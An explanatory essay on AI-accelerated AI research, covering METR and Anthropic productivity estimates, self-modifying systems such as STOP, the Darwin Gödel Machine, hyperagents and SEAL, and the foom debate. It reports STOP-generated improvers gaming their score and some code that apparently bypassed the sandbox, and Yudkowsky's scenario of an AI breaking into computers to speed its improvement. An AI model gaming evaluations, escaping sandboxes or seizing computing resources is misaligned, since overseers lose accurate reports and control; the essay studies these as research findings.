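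### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this eightfold increase might mean for research.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which extra amounts of one input help less and less if the other stays fixed. If code output rises by a factor M, and coding used to take a share β of the time, a researcher's total output rises by

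M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

So eight times the code makes the researcher about 2.8 times as productive, assuming AI doesn't help with the other half of the job.

The answer barely changes with how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If extra code is of little use without more ideas to test, researchers would move time away from coding, and they could produce eight times the code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time freed for other work would still raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute for other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold gain per hour would explain the extra code. Their total output would then rise about threefold.

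Kwa then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Other problems could lower it further. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for code they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves. At METR, for example, staff have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Researchers may also spend too much time coding with AI because they enjoy it.

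A rough figure from an earlier METR trial is that AI-written code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If that is right, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output is close to twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more. Code output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

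Kwa's central estimate is that AI makes researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code could be around 2.5-fold after discounting wordiness and code of very little value. By Kwa's formula, that would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive.

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Kwa uses a formula from AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require making researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

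### Can Kwa's estimate explain METR's?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward, asking how much faster researchers must have become if AI has doubled the overall pace. She works at METR but didn't work on its assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the premise that models improve through better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, any acceleration must come from software. To double the total rate of progress, software must improve three times as fast if it normally accounts for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds. She allows for a range of two to three times.

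Second, she argues that software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, which is four- to ninefold. She then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements faster. This is equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast, which hiring ten times as many people would not achieve.

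That is four times Kwa's estimate of 2.5. Part of the difference may be timing, since his figure describes the second quarter of 2026 and models have improved since. He also left out AI's help with work other than coding. But the two estimates would agree fairly well if METR's lower figure were right. If the overall pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Cotra's first two steps imply that researchers work between 2.2 and 2.7 times as fast. If the pace has doubled and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, they imply about five to seven times, even before the adjustment for harder problems.

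Kwa's analysis of code is more consistent with a modest acceleration than with a doubling. It is weak evidence against the doubling, because the calculation depends on rough assumptions about how labour and compute combine. METR also saw evidence that Kwa didn't have when he wrote in July.

### How reliable are researchers' own estimates?

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff give a figure close to hers. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast, though METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output.

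In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

That trial tested tools that are now far out of date, so we can't infer much from it about whether AI slows developers down today. METR tried to measure the effect again in late 2025, but the new data are hard to use (METR 2026). METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The raw results are some evidence of a speed-up. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

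A clean trial may no longer be possible, because many developers don't want to work without AI. Kwa mentions a METR survey in which engineers and researchers estimated their own speed-up at about twofold. That is much lower than Anthropic's figures, though the respondents held a wider range of jobs and may have had less capable models.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in May. Its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". Staff estimates are useful for showing a change in direction, but the early 2025 trial shows that they can get even the direction wrong.

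### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause.

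In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than twofold. But in the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under twofold and called a speedup above twofold plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

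In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, and Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

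Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That seems likely but not certain, because METR compared the latest year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow spell, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. The index also covers well-specified tasks rather than the overall progress that the policy refers to.

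The threshold also leaves out much of what speeds up progress. In Kwa's example, researchers become 3.5 times as productive over two years while compute grows eightfold. Research would go about five times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just reach a factor of two.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

The pace of progress can double without continuing to accelerate, because if the loop's strength s is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − s) times its old level. Working backwards from METR's estimates gives a rough value for s. The table assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the increase and that the pace has now settled.

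| Overall pace compared with before | Pace from AI's contribution alone | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 0.24 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.44 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.62 |

At METR's central estimate, the loop would have to become a little over twice as strong to sustain itself. Naam's figure was five to ten times, while the earlier rough estimate, a 9% gain per index point against a threshold of 15%, put the loop closer to sustaining itself. The new evidence is therefore consistent with the view that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it makes Naam's estimate look too pessimistic.

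This calculation is weakest in assuming that the pace has settled. A loop that had only recently become self-sustaining would also have produced a modest speed-up so far, and one year of scores isn't enough to distinguish a new steady pace from the start of an acceleration. Compute and staff also grew throughout the year, so the record doesn't show what AI could have done without that growth.

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If AI starts making such contributions, each new model could add more to research than the last, and the feedback loop would get stronger. If progress instead stays at about twice the old pace through 2027, that would suggest the loop is well short of sustaining itself.

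Telling the two apart may get harder, because Anthropic's models already score close to full marks on many of the benchmarks in its index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also found that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

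## What have self-modifying AI systems achieved so far?

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from AI that helps people build other models. Researchers have done less work on systems that modify themselves. Several of these systems have raised their own test scores substantially, usually by rewriting their scaffolds without changing the underlying model. A few also change their own weights, but a training algorithm computes the new values.

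How far such systems could go depends on whether each round of gains makes the next more productive, and whether the gains carry over to tasks the system never practised. It also depends on whether the system understands what it is changing or works by trial and error.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The most ambitious design, and one of the oldest, is the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who used mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

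The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. It works from a list of axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and costs of different actions, and the machine's own starting code. The axioms also define the goal, or utility, which is typically

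utility = expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now leads to higher utility than leaving the code alone. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite. A valid proof therefore has to show that the machine can expect to gain more by rewriting now than by continuing to search. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources, so the machine can't accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

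In theory, this design does well in all three respects. The machine would have a proof of what its changes do. Its gains would apply to everything the utility function covers, and a better proof searcher could find further improvements faster.

The proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the machine would have to pass up some good changes. A real machine could use only the improvements it had time to prove, and for modern AI that might be almost none. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code. The tool's effect depends on how the underlying model was trained, so even this seemingly obvious improvement may confuse the AI in some setups. Nobody could prove in advance that the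 tool will help, but it is easy to try.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had built a practical version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. Those agents test each change to themselves instead of first proving that it will help.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

One of the first such systems came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They wrote a short program, the "improver", that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scores each version and returns the best. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve:

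new improver = old improver (goal, old improver's code, language model)

The goal was to raise the average score of the programs that an improver produced on a set of practice tasks. This score measured how well the improver improved other code. The assumption was that an improver that did this well would also be good at improving itself.

The practice task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program is given strings of ten bits, each labelled by whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the right labels for new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Individual runs could get worse between rounds, because an improver that is better at puzzles isn't always better at rewriting improvers.

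With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, performance fell from round to round, though more gradually with Mixtral. Only three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver then had to make the next change. This kind of loop apparently helps only when the model is above some minimum level of ability.

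Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it on five tasks that hadn't been used in those rounds. The gains carried over surprisingly well.

| Task | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying random logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
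| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The transfer makes sense because GPT-4 had added general search methods. A common one was to keep a list of the best attempts so far and build on several at once. The improver was ordinary readable code, so GPT-4 could understand these changes roughly as a programmer would. Because GPT-4 had no access to its own weights, Zelikman and colleagues say their system falls short of full recursive self-improvement. They also didn't think its scaffolds were better than those experts design by hand.

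Some of the apparent improvements were ways of cheating the score. One program returned its answers in an unexpected format and earned an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for 10,000 revised improvers, and 0.42% of them contained code that appeared to bypass the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. Adding a warning didn't significantly change the rate. A loop that selects for high scores will keep tricks that raise the score unless someone notices them, so its scores will overstate its progress.

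### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applied the same idea to a complete coding agent. It starts with one simple agent, made up of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
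2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tries the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The parent stays in the archive unchanged, so the system builds altered versions of itself and never edits the running agent. All versions use the same language model.

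After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of 200 problems from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real Python programs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The resulting agent roughly matched the best independently checked open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51% on the same problems. It did worse than the leading closed systems.

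The changes were ones a competent engineer might make. One let the agent replace a specific piece of text in a file without rewriting the whole file. Another made it start again if its solution was empty or edited only the tests. Later versions made several attempts at each problem and used a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system to see whether the gains compounded. The Polyglot scores below come from a subset of the benchmark's tasks.

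| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. A version in which the starting agent made every change, and so never got better at making changes, gained 19 and 14. About 60% of the improvement therefore didn't depend on agents getting better at making changes. The rest suggests that better agents did make better changes, especially since progress with the fixed starting agent tapered off early. However, the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench, so the comparison may slightly overstate its advantage. Nobody knows whether the full system's score would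 have kept rising if it had run for longer.

The archive mattered even more than compounding. Without it, one bad change harmed every later version, and the system made almost no progress. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The gains carried over better for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench than for the one that evolved on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the final SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the problems, compared with 19% for the same model in the starting agent. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point with either of two Claude models. When each agent was tested on the other's benchmark, the SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on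 Polyglot to 28.9%, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, which the SWE-bench results support much better than the Polyglot ones.

The agents could read and reason about their own code, but often couldn't predict what a change would do. Nearly half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code properly. In the reduced version, where the starting agent made every change, about two-thirds had that problem. The system therefore got better at modifying itself, but was still unreliable at it.

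Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script and so update the model too. They didn't try this because training a model takes so much computing power.

### Agents that improve how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine could change only part of the system outside the model. People had written the procedure that turned an agent's failures into instructions for its next change, and no agent could alter it. This fixed procedure worked because the agents practised programming, which is also the skill needed to modify an agent. Practising poetry, for example, wouldn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

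*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that can rewrite both parts. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's had, although nobody had tailored the hyperagent to programming.

The hyperagents did much better on other tasks. They predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper with 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a system designed by people. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored zero in its original form and 59% after researchers adapted it to the task by hand. In another task, the agents wrote the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write new ones that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The best hyperagents almost always got it to jump,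 while the hand-adapted system often only got it to stand tall. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant in either task, but they had adapted themselves.

The most interesting result is that hyperagents learned something about improving agents that was useful in a new field. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robotics and gave them 50 rounds to build a grader for solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The hyperagents couldn't change their method of making improvements during this test, so the result measured what they had already learned. They raised the grader's accuracy from zero to 63%, while untrained hyperagents made no progress. Transferring only the part that makes changes led to 62% accuracy, compared with 10% for transferring only the part that does tasks.

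Much of it was good record-keeping, which helped the hyperagents learn by trial and error. Without being told to, they wrote code to track scores across versions and store notes for later rounds. In one note, they described a version that was accurate but rejected too many papers, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one. In another, they recorded that a correction had gone too far and the next version had accepted 94% of papers.

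A starting score of zero also makes the gains look larger than they are. The first agents failed at grading and paper review because they gave their answers in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came simply from fixing the format.

The evidence for compounding is weaker than the evidence for transfer. In a longer test, hyperagents could change their own methods for 200 rounds. Those with earlier experience reached 64% on mathematical grading and those starting from scratch 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the earlier improvements had compounded strongly, the experienced hyperagents should have pulled further ahead, but the others nearly caught up. Zhang and colleagues accept that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and scoring method stayed fixed, so the systems may have been approaching the limits these imposed.

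Other successors try to make each change better informed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform as a group, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. In Group-Evolving Agents, a 2026 system covered in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), two parent agents pool their code changes and test results before the next generation. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that earlier systems usually based each change on one agent's attempt at one task. Its system compares several agents' attempts at the same task to find which differences in their code matter.

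Two other systems come closer to modifying themselves while running, though they change only their scaffolds. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own program, and Live-SWE-Agent builds and revises its tools while fixing software.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets a model direct changes to its own weights. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of facts that follow from the passage. A standard training procedure then uses the list to adjust the weights, and the updated model answers questions without seeing the passage.

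A second loop teaches the model to write better notes. For each passage, the model writes several versions of its notes, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each version. The system then trains the model to imitate the version that led to the best answers. The table shows the share of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after different kinds of training.

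| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write better ones | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The small model learned to write notes that were at least as useful to it as notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. It had practised only on single passages, but the skill also carried over to a batch of 200. Most of the gain came from the first two rounds of practice, though, and further rounds added less and less.

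SEAL also learned to set up its own training for visual puzzles. Given a few examples of a puzzle, a model with about a billion weights chose how to vary them, for instance by rotating or flipping the images, and picked settings such as how long to train. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles with five attempts at each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and a training recipe designed by people solved all of them.

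When SEAL learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting, and it meant that SEAL's updates were partly undoing one another instead of compounding. *STABLE* (2025) tries to fix this by testing each update and rejecting or shrinking any that would make the model forget too much. That might protect old knowledge, but rejecting many updates will also slow the model's learning.

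Each self-edit is slow to test, because the system has to train and test a whole model to find out whether the edit helped. This takes 30 to 45 seconds even for small models. The practice on passages involved about 500 self-edits, which would take four to six hours to test one at a time. The system also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, but nobody would have checked whether they were good.

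SEAL changes its own weights by training on notes it writes about a passage. Its input includes the passage but not the weights, which are far too numerous to give it as text. A human researcher could write the notes instead, so SEAL belongs with AI that helps with AI research.

Human researchers have begun to edit AI models more directly. Zweiger and colleagues mention methods that try to locate the weights that hold a fact and change only those. An AI that used such a method on itself would be closer to deliberate self-modification than SEAL is, though changing a single fact is much easier than redesigning how it thinks.

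### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has affected a leading model more directly than any of these systems, though it does not modify itself. Engineers give it a program and an automatic way to score changes. Google's Gemini models then propose edits, the system scores the results, and later prompts include the most promising programs for the models to build on.

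Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to low-level software used in training Gemini. The software multiplies large tables of numbers by dividing them into blocks, and its speed depends on the block sizes. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing these sizes that made the software 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The work took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

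Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, reports that Gemini helped train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The Gemini models that proposed the edits did not change, though people understandably call the process self-improvement. The benefit went to later training runs. The edits produced a new rule for dividing the calculations in those runs among the chips, without changing the calculations themselves. Engineers used to do this work, and AlphaEvolve needed no insight into how Gemini thinks to do it.

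The feedback is real but weak. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, so a better Gemini can find better optimisations for its successors. But if software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, a 1% saving is worth only about two days of ordinary progress. A feedback loop would need a steady supply of such savings, and each one is specific to a particular piece of software. AlphaEvolve's method applies much more widely than its solutions do, and has produced new results in mathematics as well as engineering.

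Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google was regularly using the system to help design its next generation of AI chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was far bigger than Google's, perhaps because specialists had already spent years optimising Google's software, leaving less room for improvement.

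## Does superintelligence require an AI to redesign its own mind?

Superintelligence doesn't strictly require an AI to redesign itself, because the AI could build a separate system with any design it might have given itself. Redesigning itself might still be much faster, and an AI that wanted to keep its goals might prefer it. The self-modifying systems built so far have worked mostly by trial and error, and none understood its own weights well enough to redesign them, which would be a serious obstacle if self-redesign were the only route to superintelligence.

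### From Good's machine designer to Yudkowsky's self-rewriting mind

The original argument, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), doesn't involve self-modification. It requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and the machine it designs could be a separate one. Good thought that designing the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Developers have since made a lot of progress without much understanding of either, by training models whose weights nobody knows how to interpret.

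Eliezer Yudkowsky put self-modification at the centre of the argument in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive rise in an AI's abilities.)

Yudkowsky imagined giving an AI the programming job of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI uses the old method for its own memories, it can install the new one in itself and start its next job with a better mind. Natural selection built human brains, and brains then produced science and technology, but nothing people invented changed the basic workings of their brains. Yudkowsky's AI would improve the same mind it uses to make improvements.

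He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond that pays $10 a year earns $300 over 30 years if its owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests the interest at the same rate, it earns about $1,645. In symbols, the change is from

y = mt

to

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt)

where y is the return, t is time and m is the rate. Yudkowsky didn't think equations this simple could describe a self-improving AI. He used them to explain why trends from a world without the loop are a poor guide to a world with one.

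Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to run out of improvements almost at once or to explode. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and stalled. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of just the right strength, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely. The growth models allow for more intermediate outcomes, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace of progress and keep it at that higher level.

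The merger that Yudkowsky described doesn't strictly require an AI to edit itself either. In a fully automated laboratory, AIs would design the AIs that replaced them, so each generation's work would determine how the next generation thought. The feedback would come once per generation instead of after each edit. Yudkowsky also thought that sudden progress could come from other sources. An AI that was improving itself only slowly might break into poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent extra computers, and then improve much faster.

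### Hanson's objection, and the argument since

Hanson asked why a small group of AIs improving themselves should do so much better than a small group of people improving their tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Few tools seem better suited to improving one another, but they didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team differed from self-improving AIs because too little of what it produced improved its own abilities.

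Hanson also found the size of the claimed improvement hard to accept. He understood the claim to be that a single AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in about a week, which he put at more than 20 orders of magnitude, or 60 doublings. He argued that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, but together still produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky replied that he expected the AI to take some years to reach the critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed advanced nanotechnology. He said his argument would still hold if the explosion took two years.

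Hanson's point about small insights is a stronger argument against a lone AI rewriting itself than against automated research in general. An AI company could run millions of automated researchers that each looked for small improvements and shared what they found, which is much closer to the large community he had in mind.

By 2022, deep learning had produced powerful systems that were nothing like the readable programs Yudkowsky had imagined. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger defended the old argument on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. They say the argument was mainly meant to persuade people who doubted that AI could quickly go far beyond human ability. In their view, it never depended on Yudkowsky's best guess of a "seed AI", a small, clean program that understood its own code. Their biggest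 change of mind over the following decade came from learning that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extraordinary abilities before it did much self-improvement. In 2016, for example, AI overtook centuries of human skill at Go without redesigning itself.

A comment under Soares and Bensinger's essay disputes this history. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, which planned to build a seed AI itself, and in 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The objection seems fair, since an organisation with such a plan presumably expected self-modification to matter in practice as well as in arguments with sceptics. But expecting one method to produce superintelligence doesn't make that method necessary, and AI has since advanced much further by other methods than the institute's founders expected.

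The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that improving AI is one job among many. He expected AI to surpass people at it around the same time as at other work, and after surpassing them at many other tasks. He thought AI and human researchers would work together for a while, so progress would speed up over years rather than suddenly when one program crossed a threshold. Yudkowsky had compared human programmers to people trying to paint without the part of the brain that handles vision, and expected AI to work with code far more naturally. Christiano pointed out that existing coding models had learned to program in much the same styles and with much the same tools as people.

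He predicted that AI would improve AI through ordinary programming and machine learning research, often by trying many things in small steps. That describes AlphaEvolve and the 2026 research agents at Anthropic and OpenAI well. Soares answered that he still expected self-modification to play some part, but that his view didn't depend on it. He added that self-modification would be easier to start in a clean mind than in a huge, opaque model. So even the best-known defenders of self-modification haven't argued that superintelligence requires it.

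### Anything an AI could become, it could also build

An AI that builds successors can reach any design it could reach by editing itself. Suppose it finds an edit to its weights that would make it more intelligent. It could copy the weights into a second file, make the edit there, start the edited copy and shut itself down. The copy's weights would be exactly the same as if the AI had edited itself, so the copy would behave in the same way. The AI could also copy its memories and unfinished work. The same steps work for a change to its code or architecture, and for any series of changes.

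In practice, an AI may even be able to reach more designs by building successors than by editing itself. An AI that edits itself a little at a time has to keep working after every change. If the best design is very different from the current one, and the designs in between work badly, the AI would have to replace itself all at once, which is much the same as building a successor.

What does change is the cost, the speed and how much the new system keeps.

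| | Edits itself while running | Edits a copy | Trains a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed | Enough to test the edit | Enough for tests and a second copy | Enough for tests and a training run |
| Time for each step | As long as the tests take | Almost the same | Often months |
| What the new system keeps | Everything the edit leaves alone | The same, if the AI also copies its memory | Only what training passes on |
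| If the change goes wrong | It may damage the AI that has to notice the fault | The original can reject the copy | The original can reject the new model |

For an AI, editing itself while running is barely different from editing a copy of itself, and editing the copy is safer. The big difference is between editing an existing model and training a new one, and that difference depends on whether the AI knows which edit to make.

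Lermen treats self-redesign separately for this reason. He thinks an AI that understood its own thinking would get fast feedback from its changes, making a very rapid takeoff likely. AIs that do research on systems they don't understand would get slower feedback. He finds the outcome in that case harder to predict, though he still expects them to speed up progress substantially. One could go further and argue that only an AI that understood minds could find some designs in a reasonable time, because they are so hard to find by trial and error.

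That is the best argument for necessity, but it would only require that someone understand how the AI works. Human researchers or another AI could gain that understanding and use it to design a successor. Automated research also doesn't need one continuous self to build on its own results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes automated research as a process in which improvement builds up across many systems instead of within one.

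Some evidence also suggests that improving a mind doesn't require understanding how it works. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without any such understanding, and with brains only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He saw no sign that improvements had become harder to find. He took this as a reason to think that minds well above the human level are within reach, but it also shows that a blind process can find better minds. Evolution took millions of years, but modern training is far quicker. It has produced models that write most of Anthropic's code, although nobody could have set those models' weights by hand.

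So self-redesign isn't needed to reach superintelligence eventually. Whether it's needed by the end of 2029 depends on how much time it would save.

### How generation time limits an explosion

Ord's paper helps to show how much difference faster rounds of improvement could make. Most growth models treat progress as smooth, but an AI can't help to build its successor's successor until somebody has finished the successor. Ord therefore counts progress in separate rounds. Round n takes a time Tₙ, the generation time, and adds an amount ΔAₙ to the AI's ability. He proves that ability can go to infinity by some fixed date only if both of these conditions hold:

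T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

If both conditions hold, ability always reaches infinity in a finite time. The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last. The rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which adds up to 12 months. Adding the same amount of ability in each round would then be enough to reach infinity within a year.

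If the rounds shrink more slowly, with round n taking 6/n months, they last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and so on. Only three rounds fit into the first year, and the total time grows without limit as the rounds continue. Ability then never reaches infinity by any fixed date, however much each round adds. For that to happen, the rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite.

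The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early version in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AIs running on those computers took over the work of improving them, each doubling would halve the time to the next. The doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so computer speed would become infinite after four years. But Ord notes that each new generation of chips takes time to produce and has tended to need more labour and money than the last.

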